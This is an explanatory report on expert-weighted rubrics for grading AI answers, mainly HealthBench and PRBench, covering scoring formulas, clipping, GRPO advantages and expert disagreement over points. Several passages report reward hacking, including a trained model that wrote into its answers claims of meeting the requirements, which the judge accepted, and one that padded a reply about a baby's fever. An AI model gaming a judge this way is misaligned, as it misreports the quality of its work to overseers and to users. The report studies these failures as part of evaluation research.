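# Expert-Assigned Points in Rubrics for AI Answers, and What Happens When Experts Disagree on Them

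## What a points rubric is and how it becomes a training reward

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a piece of work. Rubrics come from education, where they let two teachers mark the same essay against the same standards, and developers of large language models now use them to grade answers to open-ended questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this practice, sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric produces one overall judgment. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, separately. An atomic rubric lists single statements, and the grader decides only whether the answer satisfies each one.

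In many atomic rubrics, each statement has a number of points that sets how much it counts. The person who writes the rubric, often a professional in the field, chooses that number. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations for testing models. Experts in finance and law wrote the rubrics for *PRBench* (2025), assigning whole-number points from −10 to 10.

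### A short medical example

A clinician writes to an AI assistant about a haemophilia patient with a large joint bleed. Replacement clotting factor has not stopped the bleeding, blood pressure is falling, and the clinician is not sure what to do. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, list four HealthBench criteria for this message:

- The answer tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences (+10).
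- The answer fails to direct the user to call for emergency help (−10).
- The answer mentions fluid resuscitation (+7).
- The answer recommends factor replacement and gives a specific dose (+8).

Each line is a criterion, and the signed number is its points, which many papers call a weight. The line with −10 is a penalty criterion, which describes something the answer should not do. A second language model, the judge, reads the answer and gives each line a verdict of met or not met. The assistant in this case, a product of Ravichandran and colleagues' company, discussed fluids and clotting factor but gave no dose and did not tell the clinician to call anyone. The verdicts, from top to bottom, were not met, met, met and not met.

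An answer that "meets" a penalty criterion loses points, because it shows the fault the criterion describes. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, instruct the judge to return "true" for a penalty criterion when the fault is present. The rubric rules in *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on decisions in hospital care, require each penalty to describe something a grader can mark as present, such as the mention of a wrong medication. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead use positive wording, such as "The response avoids misinformation", and give credit for satisfying it, so a rubric without negative numbers may still contain warnings against harm.

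An answer's score is the sum of the points for all the criteria it meets, here −10 + 7 = −3. Dividing this by the maximum achievable score, which is the sum of the rubric's positive points (25), gives a normalized score of −0.12. Some training set-ups clip negative scores to 0, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) does in its reward formula, while Wang and colleagues leave them negative.

The usual reason for weighting criteria instead of counting them, given in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), is that with equal weights, several minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one. For example, suppose one answer to the haemophilia message opens with the call for help and has nothing else on the list, while another covers fluids and dosing but omits the call. If each criterion adds or subtracts one point, the two answers tie. With the listed points, the first earns 10 and the second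 earns 5.

Points do not eliminate the problem, because a sum always lets an answer partly make up for failing an important criterion by meeting several lesser ones. For example, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a model trained on summed medical rubrics that answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters. The reply failed both of the physician-written criteria for that message, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in verbose text.

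### Why use a rubric at all

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. It needs a score for every output, and in some fields a simple program can supply one. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model on mathematics by comparing its final answer with the known result, and on programming by running its code against test cases. The developers avoided learned scoring models for these reasoning tasks because they found that a model learns to exploit the scoring model's weaknesses during large-scale training, a failure known as reward hacking.

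No such check exists for the clinician's message. Many different replies would be acceptable, and a good one has to get several things right. One workaround is to train a scoring model on people's choices between pairs of answers, but Gunjal and colleagues note that these models tend to learn superficial features like length and formatting. Another is to ask a judge for a single rating from 1 to 10. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rubrics for medical questions, their best variant scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on such ratings.

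That result is good evidence for using written criteria but weak evidence for assigning points to them. In the best variant, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of adding up points. Also, GPT-4o wrote the rubrics from reference answers, so no physician had set the importance labels.

Rubrics also allow partial credit. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, note that a right-or-wrong check has only two reward levels, while a rubric has many. Early in training, nearly all answers are poor, and a right-or-wrong check would fail them all. A rubric can still score an answer that gets one thing right above an answer that gets nothing right, and training can use that difference to improve the model.

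### From scores to a reward

Most of the rubric-training work discussed here uses a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning. With a rubric it runs as follows. The model in training produces several answers to the same prompt. The judge gives its verdicts on each answer, and a program turns them into a normalized score, which serves as that answer's reward. The program then compares each reward with the others in the group and computes an advantage:

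A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's reward, m is the group's mean reward, and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how widely they spread. Training makes an answer's words more probable if its advantage is positive, meaning it did better than the model's average attempt at this prompt, and less probable if its advantage is negative. The last step updates the model's parameters accordingly, with a limit on the size of each update and usually a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The cycle then repeats with new answers.

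Suppose the model produces four answers to the haemophilia message. The fourth has the same verdicts as the real answer above, and the other three are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Criteria met | Normalized score, clipped | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for help first, gives fluids and a dose | +10, +7, +8 | 1.00 | +1.31 |
| Calls for help first, gives fluids | +10, +7 | 0.68 | +0.44 |
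| Calls for help first, nothing else | +10 | 0.40 | −0.33 |
| Gives fluids, never calls for help | −10, +7 | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean is 0.52 and the standard deviation is about 0.37. The third answer gets the most urgent thing right but still has a negative advantage, because two other answers scored higher. If every other answer in the group had scored 0, its advantage would be positive. An answer's advantage depends only on how its score compares with those of other attempts at the same prompt.

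The reward is also a single number for the whole answer, so this round of training makes the fourth answer's sound advice on fluids less probable along with the rest of its text. Wang and colleagues' main complaint about rubric rewards is that a long and expensive grading pass produces only one number, which does not identify the decisions that earned or lost points. Training can separate the good parts of answers from the bad only over many groups.

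If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the rubric contributes nothing to the update. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs on science questions, all eight answers received full credit in 41.2% of groups late in training. That run is an extreme case, because the model had learned to include claims that its answer met the requirements, and the judge often accepted them.

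Wang and colleagues sample 8 answers per prompt, Gunjal and colleagues 16, Bhattarai and colleagues 32, and Shao and colleagues 64. Bhattarai and colleagues also compare each answer with the mean of the other answers instead of the mean of all. For a group of G answers, this multiplies the numerator by G/(G − 1), or about 1.03 at their group size, so it has little effect. Dr. GRPO, a variant described in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), makes a more substantial change by leaving out the division by the standard deviation. With the division, two answers that score 0.50 and 0.54 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as two answers that score 0 and 1. Without it, a small difference in scores produces only a small difference in advantages. Neither variant changes which answers score above the average.

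### What experts can disagree about

Experts can disagree about which criteria belong in a rubric, how many points each criterion deserves, and whether a given answer meets it. Published agreement figures often group these disagreements under a phrase like "expert agreement on rubrics", so it helps to consider each separately.

Experts can disagree about which criteria belong in a rubric and about how many points each is worth. *PRBench* reports 93.9% agreement between experts on whether its criteria are valid, but two lawyers could both accept a criterion as valid and still give it 3 points and 9. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that when a rubric left out important failures, using a stronger judge did not fix the training. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model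 from before training.

Points disagreement means that experts accept the same criterion but give it different numbers. One HealthBench rubric that Wang and colleagues reproduce concerns a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. The rubric gives 9 points for direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for advice to text less and make more calls. A second physician could easily agree that the advice about calls is sensible but give it 2 points, or could want to take more than 5 points off an answer that omits when to see a doctor. The two physicians would differ on how much each piece of advice matters relative to the others, without either being wrong about neck pain, and there may be no fact that settles their disagreement.

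Verdict disagreement arises later, when graders apply the rubric to an answer. Two graders can agree that telling the user to call for help belongs in the rubric and deserves 10 points, but disagree about whether "consider getting a colleague to look at this" meets that criterion.

This report is about disagreement over points, but the other two kinds of disagreement matter because they can't be fully separated from it in practice. In the haemophilia rubric, an answer with no call for help both misses the +10 and incurs the −10, a swing of 20 in a rubric whose maximum is 25. A physician who wrote one criterion where this rubric has two would have given the call less influence without assigning fewer points to any criterion. *Not All Criteria Matter* describes the same effect among positive criteria, where overlapping statements give repeated credit for one property. A comparison of experts'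 points therefore needs a fixed list of criteria, or it will mix disagreement over points with disagreement over which criteria to include.

Points also determine how much a mistaken verdict changes the score. Bhattarai and colleagues analyze this for positive points, assuming that the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large. The random error in the total then shrinks as the effective number of criteria grows. They define this number as the square of the summed points divided by the sum of the squared points. Ten criteria with equal points have an effective number of ten. If one of them has 10 points and the other nine have 1 each, the effective number is 361/109, or about 3.3, and the score depends heavily on the verdict for the 10-point criterion. They acknowledge that the independence assumption is generous, since the judge's systematic errors do not average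 out.

How consistently experts assign points to the same criteria and how much their inconsistency affects the reward are separate questions. If two physicians give 4 and 9 points to a criterion that every sampled answer meets, the advantages are the same with either value, ignoring clipping. But if only one of two answers meets the criterion, a one-point difference can reverse their order.

The evidence for the two questions also comes from different sources. Much of the training research, including work by Gunjal and colleagues and by Bhattarai and colleagues, uses rubrics and weights generated by a language model. Such experiments can show what changing the weights does, but not how much real experts would differ. Exceptions include *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), which used human-written rubrics for problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics.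 Those rubrics average 18 criteria per problem, each requiring a separate judgment of importance.

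## How HealthBench turns physicians' points into a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations. Each ends with a user's message, and the model being tested has to write the reply. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI produced the conversations partly by generating them synthetically and partly by having people deliberately probe models for failures. The same article says OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. The median conversation has 11, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that uses 30 for every case.

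Each criterion also has a tag for the quality it tests. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the benchmark in a public library of evaluation code, reports that 39% of criteria test completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions. The shares of points could be quite different.

### The rule and a worked example

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. As in the haemophilia example, an answer's score is its total points divided by the sum of the rubric's positive points, so penalties affect only the numerator. The benchmark score is the mean of these scores over all conversations.

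Suppose a man writes that his chest feels tight when he climbs stairs. A physician, here called physician A, writes this rubric (the case is invented):

- The answer advises him to see a doctor the same day (+10).
- The answer lists warning signs that call for an ambulance (+6).
- The answer asks about his medicines and any earlier heart trouble (+4).
- The answer tells him the cause is probably muscular (−8).

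The maximum achievable score is 20. Three answers come back:

| Answer | Criteria met | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +10, +6 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Y | +10, +6, +4, −8 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Z | +10 | 10 | 0.50 |

The worst possible answer offers the false reassurance and nothing else, which gives −8/20, or −0.40.

Y scores higher than Z, even though physician A penalized a statement in Y by 8 points, because the two lesser criteria add 10. That ranking is debatable. Both answers tell the man to see a doctor today, but he may not go if he has just read that it's probably a muscle. Physician A never compared Y with Z, and the ranking follows from four numbers that were each assigned to a single criterion.

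### What follows from dividing and averaging

If physician A had written +5, +3, +2 and −4, every score above would be the same, because only the ratios between the points matter. Two physicians, one generous with points and one sparing, could therefore give different numbers to all four criteria without changing any model's score. Comparing only their numbers would show disagreement on all four.

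The same number of points can also have very different effects in different rubrics. The 6-point criterion accounts for 0.30 of the score here, but would account for 0.10 in a rubric whose positive points total 60. When a physician gives many criteria 10 points, each one counts for less. One finance rubric in *PRBench*, for a question about keeping a bank's liquidity above the legal minimum, begins with four criteria at +10 and two at +7. Those six alone total 54 points, so each "critically important" +10 criterion accounts for less than a fifth of the score, whereas 10 points account for half in physician A's rubric.

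Adding a penalty doesn't change the value of any other criterion, because penalties don't count toward the denominator. Removing a positive criterion, however, increases the effect of every penalty. Without the +6 criterion, the maximum falls to 14 and the penalty for false reassurance lowers the score by 0.57 instead of 0.40. Scores can also fall below −1. A rubric with one criterion at +5 and two at −10 can produce a score of −4, which cancels four perfect answers elsewhere in the average.

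In that average, every conversation counts equally, however many points its rubric contains. A physician can give the call for help enough points to dominate the haemophilia rubric, but that conversation still counts no more than the one about neck pain. How much emergencies affect the overall score depends on how many emergency conversations OpenAI included. Inspect Evals lists 482 conversations on emergency referrals (9.6%) and 1,097 on global health (21.9%).

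The error bars on a HealthBench score estimate how much the score would move with a different sample of conversations. They treat each physician's points as fixed, so they don't reflect disagreement over points. To compute them, the Inspect Evals code resamples the conversations with replacement 1,000 times and recalculates the mean each time. In its test runs on 250 conversations, the standard error was about 0.02.

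### When a category has only penalties

Because the score is divided by the sum of the positive points, a rubric needs at least one positive criterion. Every prompt in *PRBench* has one, so this condition is met for whole rubrics. A separate score for a category such as accuracy or communication needs a positive criterion within that category. If the −8 is the only criterion tagged as accuracy in physician A's rubric, calculating the accuracy score would require dividing by zero.

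A category's score is hard to interpret when the category has few positive points. Inspect Evals gives an example rubric for a woman who is nervous about starting insulin. Its positive criteria total 22 points, and its accuracy criteria are +5 for explaining why insulin is needed and −8 for inventing clinical details. An answer that meets all the positive criteria but invents a detail would score 0.64 overall and −0.60 on accuracy.

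*PRBench* handles this with what its developers call min-normalized scoring, which measures an answer from the worst possible total instead of from zero. Let P be the sum of the positive points and N the sum of the negative points, so that N is itself a negative number:

min-normalized score = (points earned − N) / (P − N)

For physician A, P is 20 and N is −8. X gets 24/28, or 0.86, Y gets 0.71, Z gets 0.64 and the worst possible answer gets 0. The order is the same as before, and every score must fall between 0 and 1. The accuracy category, which contains only penalties, can now be scored too. An answer gets 1 if it avoids the false reassurance and 0 if it offers it.

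*PRBench* gives another reason, which is that the ordinary score depends on how the physician phrases a criterion. Physician A could have replaced the penalty with "The answer does not call the cause muscular" at +8. The maximum would then be 28, and X's ordinary score would rise from 0.80 to 0.86, even though the text and the clinical opinion are the same. The min-normalized score is 0.86 with either wording.

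The drawback of min-normalized scoring is that it gives an answer credit for avoiding faults it had no chance to commit. A blank reply to the man with chest tightness scores 0 under HealthBench's rule but 0.29 under min-normalized scoring, and heavier penalties in the rubric would raise the min-normalized score further. *PRBench* uses min-normalized scores only to compare categories and keeps HealthBench's rule for its headline results.

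The choice between the two makes no difference when training with GRPO. All the answers in a group share one rubric, so each version only shifts and rescales the same point totals. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes both effects. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so there the denominator does affect the size of the update.

### Where scores below zero are clipped

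Published descriptions of HealthBench's scoring rule differ on when it clips scores. The pseudocode from Ravichandran and colleagues clips each answer's score to between 0 and 1 before averaging. *PRBench*, which takes its formula from HealthBench, averages first and replaces the mean with 0 only if it is negative. Inspect Evals also allows single answers to have negative scores and clips the final score. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 models on five medical benchmarks, describes the same order for HealthBench Professional, a later version of the benchmark. These three agree, so HealthBench very likely clips only the final mean, contrary to the pseudocode.

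Clipping each answer's score instead of only the mean can make a large difference. If a model scores 0.80 on one conversation and −0.40 on another, its mean is 0.20 when only the mean is clipped and 0.40 when each score is. Clipping each score never lowers a model's result, and it helps most where negative scores are common. They may well be common in HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations on which models often score near zero. Ravichandran and colleagues compare their product with OpenAI's published scores on that subset. If the code they ran matches their pseudocode, some of their product's lead could come from the clipping.

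In training, each answer's score is used as a reward, so there is no final mean to clip. Some developers clip negative rewards and others keep them. The table shows how each choice affects a group of four replies graded with physician A's rubric.

| Reply | Score | Advantage, no clipping | Advantage, each answer clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | +1.25 | +1.39 |
| Z | 0.50 | +0.60 | +0.51 |
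| Blank or irrelevant | 0 | −0.49 | −0.95 |
| False reassurance only | −0.40 | −1.36 | −0.95 |

When negative scores are clipped to zero, training discourages the useless reply exactly as strongly as the dangerous one. If every reply in a group scores zero or less, clipping makes all the rewards equal and the model learns nothing from the group, although the unclipped scores would still have steered it away from the false reassurance. Such groups are most likely early in training or on prompts the model handles badly.

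Even with clipping, an answer with enough positive points loses the full penalty, as Y does when it drops from 1.00 to 0.60. A floor on scores can also help in training. For example, under the rubric with one criterion at +5 and two at −10, a group of four replies might score 1, 0, 0 and −4. Without clipping, the −4 lowers the mean to −0.75, so the two replies that met no criterion get positive advantages of 0.39, and training would make them more probable.

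### The objection that points have no stated reason

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) object to HealthBench's points in *GAPS*, a rival medical benchmark whose first release has 92 questions on lung cancer. They say people write and weight each HealthBench criterion "without a transparent rationale for why one element is prioritized over another". As a result, they argue, graders may hold different questions to different subjective standards, and nothing connects the points to the strength of the medical evidence.

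Two of the rubrics that Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce illustrate the complaint. In one, a clinician reports that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is "going downhill fast" and that oxygen is still dropping. The rubric gives 5 points for an early and clear emergency referral and 5 for a relevant reply that does not ask for unnecessary context, so omitting the referral lowers the score by 0.50. In the haemophilia rubric, two criteria cover the call for help, and omitting it lowers the score by 0.80. Both patients are getting worse despite treatment. The physicians may have had good reasons for scoring the two cases so differently, but the rubrics don't include them.

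*GAPS* replaces personal judgment with tiers. A software agent reads a clinical guideline and the literature behind it, then sorts what a good answer should contain into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have items. Errors fall into four levels of harm. An item's weight depends on its tier, and any error at the highest level, such as recommending a contraindicated drug, sets the whole score to 0. If physician A's false reassurance counted as such an error, Y would score 0 and fall below Z, regardless of any extra detail.

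This makes the weighting uniform and easy to inspect, an advantage over a system in which 262 physicians each use their own sense of what 7 points means. But it doesn't justify the weights, because someone still has to decide how much more a must-have item is worth than a nice-to-have one. The agent follows GRADE, a standard method for rating the certainty of medical evidence and the strength of recommendations. A well-supported recommendation can still be a minor part of the right reply to a particular patient, so GRADE alone can't determine how much leaving it out should lower a score. Chen, Sun and colleagues also report 90% agreement between their automated grading and the consensus of five senior clinicians, but that figure measures agreement on verdicts and isn't evidence for the weights.

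For their later benchmark, *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), HealthBench's developers had three or more physicians write and adjudicate each rubric over three phases. That should make the points depend less on one person's habits. But the agreed points can still lack a published reason, and they don't show how far apart the physicians were at first. The original benchmark also has a Consensus subset of 3,671 conversations, which grades only 34 behaviours that physicians strongly agreed on. This helps decide which criteria belong in a rubric, but helps much less with how many points each deserves.

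### Adjusting the score for length

A sum of points tends to favour long answers. Each extra paragraph is another chance to meet a positive criterion, and unless a penalty covers padding, the extra text costs nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges this and reports HealthBench results with a correction for length. OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, measured how scores rose with length, and fitted a straight line. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the change per 500 characters is:

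| Version | Change per 500 characters |
|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 |

The very small figure for Consensus makes sense if its few agreed behaviours take little space to carry out.

The correction is large enough to change how models rank. Among the five models OpenAI compares on HealthBench, GPT-5.1, whose answers average 4,222 characters, has the highest score before adjustment (64.2) and the lowest after it (50.9). GPT-5, whose answers average 2,904 characters, drops from 63.1 to 57.7 and moves into first place. The 10,900-character reply about a baby's fever, described earlier, would lose about 53 points.

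In effect, the adjustment adds to every rubric a penalty criterion that no physician wrote. Its size is based on the behaviour of OpenAI's models, so it reflects how many points extra text usually earns, not a clinical judgment about how much text is too much. It also applies equally to useful and useless text. In physician A's rubric, asking about medicines and heart trouble is worth 4 of 20 points, or 20 on the 0-to-100 scale, so a model could use 3,000 characters to do it and still gain points overall. In a rubric with 100 positive points, meeting a criterion worth 2 lowers the score if it takes more than about 330 characters. *GAPS*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues, instead subtracts a small amount for each passage that matches nothing in the rubric. This spares a long answer whose content is all relevant, but it penalises a true and helpful remark that the rubric's author didn't think of.

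HealthBench Professional has adjusted scores for length from the start. It contains 525 tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, in three areas: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Hicks and colleagues selected them from 15,079 candidates, favoring ones that recent OpenAI models found difficult. *InclusionMed* shows the order of operations. Its developers sampled eight answers per task from each model, adjusted each of the 4,200 scores for length, averaged them and clipped only the mean. The upper limit has no effect under the original rule, because penalties can only subtract, but it can matter when scores are adjusted for length. A perfect answer of 1,000 characters enters the average at 102.94, so a model that is brief on one task can offset a small part of what it misses on another.

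## What experts are told when they set points

How far two experts can differ over points depends partly on their instructions. An expert who can assign any whole number from −10 to 10 has more room to differ from a colleague than one who picks from four labels. Five datasets from 2025 and 2026 show the arrangements between these two and how each affects disagreement over points.

*PRBench*, the finance and law benchmark, has the same range of points as HealthBench. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a range half as wide for 101 questions that a person might give to an AI system that searches the web and writes a report. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) lets chemists, physicists, consultants and finance professionals choose only a label for each criterion, then converts the labels to numbers. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives points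 as decimals for 203 everyday and work-related research tasks in Chinese and English. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) presents MBABench-2.0, which has a single list of 129 criteria for all its tasks.

| Dataset | Choice made for each criterion | Possible numbers |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench | One of six levels, then a whole number in its band | 1–3, 4–7 or 8–10, positive or negative |
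| ResearchRubrics | A number tied to one of six levels | 1, 2–3 or 4–5, positive or negative |
| ProfBench | One of four levels | 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| LifeSearch | A decimal | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 |
| MBABench-2.0 | One of four levels, once for all tasks | Depends on the level and on a fixed weight for the category |

### Levels defined in words

The 182 professionals who wrote the rubrics for *PRBench* first choose a severity level and only then a number within its band. The three positive levels are:

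- Critically important (+8 to +10): without this, the answer would fail to address the question adequately.
- Important (+4 to +7): this makes the answer deeper, more accurate or more complete, but an answer can be acceptable without it.
- Slightly important (+1 to +3): this is a nice-to-have detail.

The penalties follow the same pattern. "Slightly detrimental" (−1 to −3) means a minor issue or an irrelevant tangent. "Detrimental" (−4 to −7) means a significant error in an answer that is still broadly valid. "Critically detrimental" (−8 to −10) means an error severe enough to make the answer invalid, harmful or unethical.

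These definitions change the question the expert answers. "How much does this matter, out of 10?" has no right answer, but two lawyers can argue about "Would the answer be acceptable without it?" by pointing to the client's situation. If one lawyer gave a criterion 3 points and the other gave it 9, as in the earlier example, the first would be calling it optional and the second would be claiming that any answer without it fails. They might well settle that disagreement by talking. *PRBench* says that choosing a level first "helps reduce noise and inconsistency in weight assignments". This is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare experts who had the levels with experts who didn't.

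Sharma and colleagues use nearly the same six levels with fewer numbers: 4 and 5 for critically important, 2 and 3 for important, and 1 for slightly important, with matching penalties. They expect the scale to make people and models agree more consistently during grading. That agreement would be about graders' verdicts, and the scale could improve it even if experts chose very different numbers.

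In LifeSearch, Wang and colleagues ask annotators to weight each criterion by its relative importance for fulfilling the user's request, but they don't define in words how a 0.6 differs from a 0.7. Some of the resulting disagreement is harmless, because doubling every weight in a rubric leaves the scores unchanged, as in HealthBench. But differences in how widely annotators spread their weights can change the scores. The instructions allow one annotator to use weights from 0.7 to 1.0, so that the most important criterion counts about 1.4 times as much as the least important, and another to use weights from 0.1 to 1.0, so that it counts ten times as much.

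LifeSearch also has no penalties. Under its writing rules, annotators must state the desired behaviour positively, so scores can't fall below zero, which avoids the problem that min-normalized scoring addresses. But annotators can mark a dangerous statement as worse than a missing detail only by giving a high weight to the statement's absence, and an answer that never mentions the subject then earns that weight.

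Even when each level is defined in words, experts may rate most criteria as important. In ProfBench (Wang et al.), 23.4% of criteria are critical, 49.8% major, 23.9% minor and only 2.9% additional, the lowest level. This is not necessarily a mistake, since experts naturally write down what matters to them, but it means the points separate criteria much less than the scale allows.

Two professions can also use the same scale differently. In *PRBench*, weights near both extremes are more common in law than in finance, although both groups had the same definitions. Legal questions may have more essential elements, such as a filing deadline, or lawyers may be quicker to call an element essential. The weights don't show which explanation is right, because the lawyers and finance experts weighted different criteria.

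### The room inside a band

Experts who agree on the importance level of every criterion can still rank answers differently. In an invented example, a business owner asks whether she can dismiss an employee who is on sick leave. Two lawyers using the bands from *PRBench* agree that a warning about unlawful dismissal is critically important, and both give it 10 points. They also agree that advice on keeping records and an explanation of the notice period are important, but the first lawyer gives these criteria 4 points each and the second gives them 7 each. The first lawyer's points therefore rank an answer with only the warning above an answer with only the other two items, by 10 points to 8, while the second lawyer's points rank it below, by 10 to 14.

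| Answer | First lawyer (10, 4, 4) | Second lawyer (10, 7, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the warning only | 10/18 = 0.56 | 10/24 = 0.42 |
| Gives records and notice, no warning | 8/18 = 0.44 | 14/24 = 0.58 |

The answer with the warning scores higher under the first lawyer's points, but lower under the second lawyer's. If a training group contained only these two answers, the choice of lawyer would decide which one the model learned to imitate.

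Shorter bands don't remove the problem. On the scale that Sharma and colleagues use, the warning could have 5 points and the other two criteria 2 each or 3 each. Those two criteria would then total either 4 points, less than the warning, or 6, more than the warning, so the ranking would flip in the same way.

Only the ratios between points matter, so a band's width in points is a poor measure of how much freedom it gives experts. In *PRBench*, the highest value in the top band is 1.25 times the lowest (10 against 8), compared with 1.75 times in the middle band and 3 times in the bottom band. Two experts who choose the same level for every criterion can still differ widely, because one critically important criterion can be worth anywhere from about 2.7 slightly important ones (8 against 3) to ten (10 against 1).

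The bands also make it harder to interpret the gap between two experts' numbers. Experts who write 7 and 8 disagree about whether an answer could be acceptable without the criterion, while experts who write 4 and 7 agree about that. An average difference in points would still count the second pair as the larger disagreement.

Experts may not use the full range of each band. In the liquidity rubric from *PRBench* mentioned earlier, the first eight criteria all have 10 or 7 points, the tops of their bands. An expert who always picks the top of a band is choosing only a level, which then determines the number. If most experts did this, they would disagree within bands much less than the rules permit, but one rubric is far too little evidence to show that they do.

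Wang and colleagues remove this freedom in ProfBench. A critical criterion is always worth 4 points, a major one 3, a minor one 2 and an additional one 1, so two experts who agree on the levels must assign the same points. But the developers have also decided for the experts that two major criteria (6 points) always outweigh one critical criterion (4 points). Both lawyers would have to rate the answer without the warning higher, unless they moved the other two criteria down to minor, which would only produce a tie.

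The four numbers are also so close together that they make little difference to the score. A rubric in ProfBench has 30.6 criteria on average. If its levels follow the overall shares, the effective number of criteria is about 28.7 by the formula that Bhattarai and colleagues use, so the total is close to a simple count of criteria met. A critical criterion contributes about 4.5% of the score, compared with about 3.4% if the expert had called it major. Disagreement by one level therefore hardly changes the score, but the score also reflects little of the expert's judgment of importance, and meeting many lesser criteria can easily make up for failing a critical one.

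### Essential criteria in a sum

In ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues define criteria worth ±4 or ±5 points as mandatory and those worth 3 or less in either direction as optional. They use HealthBench's scoring rule, except that the judge can also give half credit. An answer that misses a +5 criterion can therefore make up all five points by meeting an optional +3 and an optional +2, although the word "mandatory" suggests that an answer can't do well without satisfying the criterion.

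The label still helps readers interpret the results. Sharma and colleagues point out that a score of 60% could reflect dangerous gaps in core requirements or only a lack of polish, so they report failures on mandatory and optional criteria separately. An expert's choice between 3 and 4 therefore changes the score only slightly but greatly affects how the developers describe a failure.

In LifeSearch, annotators mark each criterion as "must have" or "nice to have" and separately give it a weight, but Wang and colleagues compute the score from the weight alone. The scoring rule does not prevent an annotator from giving 0.4 to a must-have and 0.6 to a nice-to-have in the same task. The judge sees the label when deciding whether an answer passes, so the label could still affect the score by influencing that decision. The labels also make it possible to check an annotator's weights for consistency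 without a second person. If an annotator's must-haves often weigh less than their nice-to-haves, the weights are unreliable.

MBABench-2.0 comes closest to making important criteria mandatory in effect. Its main result is a pass rate. Poeltl and colleagues pass a spreadsheet only if its final calculations are correct and its violations stay within a limit for each importance level. They allow at most one violation among the 12 criteria at the top level, which they call ultra important. They allow some violations because the judge sometimes reports a fault that isn't there. A spreadsheet with a wrong valuation therefore fails, however many lesser criteria it meets. The best system passes only 16% of tasks.

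A pass rule makes exact points irrelevant but the choice of level more important. If an expert moves a criterion into the top level, the strictest limit applies to it, which can turn a pass into a fail. The rule would also provide little training signal at that pass rate, since most attempts would receive the same result.

### Fixed weights for categories

When a score is a plain sum of points, a topic counts for more if an expert writes more criteria about it, as with the call for help in the haemophilia rubric. *PRBench* tries to prevent this by telling experts not to repeat a criterion, so that an answer doesn't lose points twice for one mistake. But this instruction can't determine how finely to divide a topic. An expert could write one criterion about tax, or six about different tax rules without repeating any.

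ProfBench shows that the number of criteria of each kind can determine how much that kind counts. About 62.9% of its criteria concern reasoning, 34.1% concern finding the right information and 3.0% concern style. Since the criteria carry nearly equal points, style must account for a very small part of the total. That share follows from how many style criteria the experts happened to write, and Wang and colleagues don't describe anyone choosing it.

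In MBABench-2.0, each of the 12 categories keeps the same weight from task to task, so a category doesn't gain influence just because more of its criteria apply. Poeltl and colleagues grade between 105 and 126 criteria per task, because 36 of the 129 apply only to some tasks. One of these requires a single labelled date that drives the whole timeline, which makes sense only for a model that covers a period of time. As an invented example of the weighting, suppose formatting has 10% of the score and contains five equally important criteria, so each counts for 2%. If the developers add five more, each counts for 1% and formatting still counts for 10%, whereas in a plain sum its points would have doubled.

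With this design, two experts who divide a topic differently give it the same total influence. If they disagree about the importance of criteria within a category, that only changes how its points are divided. The remaining disagreement is about the category weights, which apply to all 101 tasks. When many experts each weight their own tasks, a generous view of formatting in one task and a strict view in another partly cancel in the average, but a mistaken category weight does not cancel because every task shares it.

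The fixed weights also make criteria at the same importance level count differently. A criterion that shares its category with three others counts for more than one that shares an equally weighted category with twenty. A single list suits spreadsheets because good financial models have a lot in common, such as keeping inputs apart from calculations. Where professional conventions differ, Poeltl and colleagues choose one and include it in the written house standards they give every system. It would be much harder to write one list for medical questions as different as a haemophilia emergency and a sore neck.

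### What the quality checks measured

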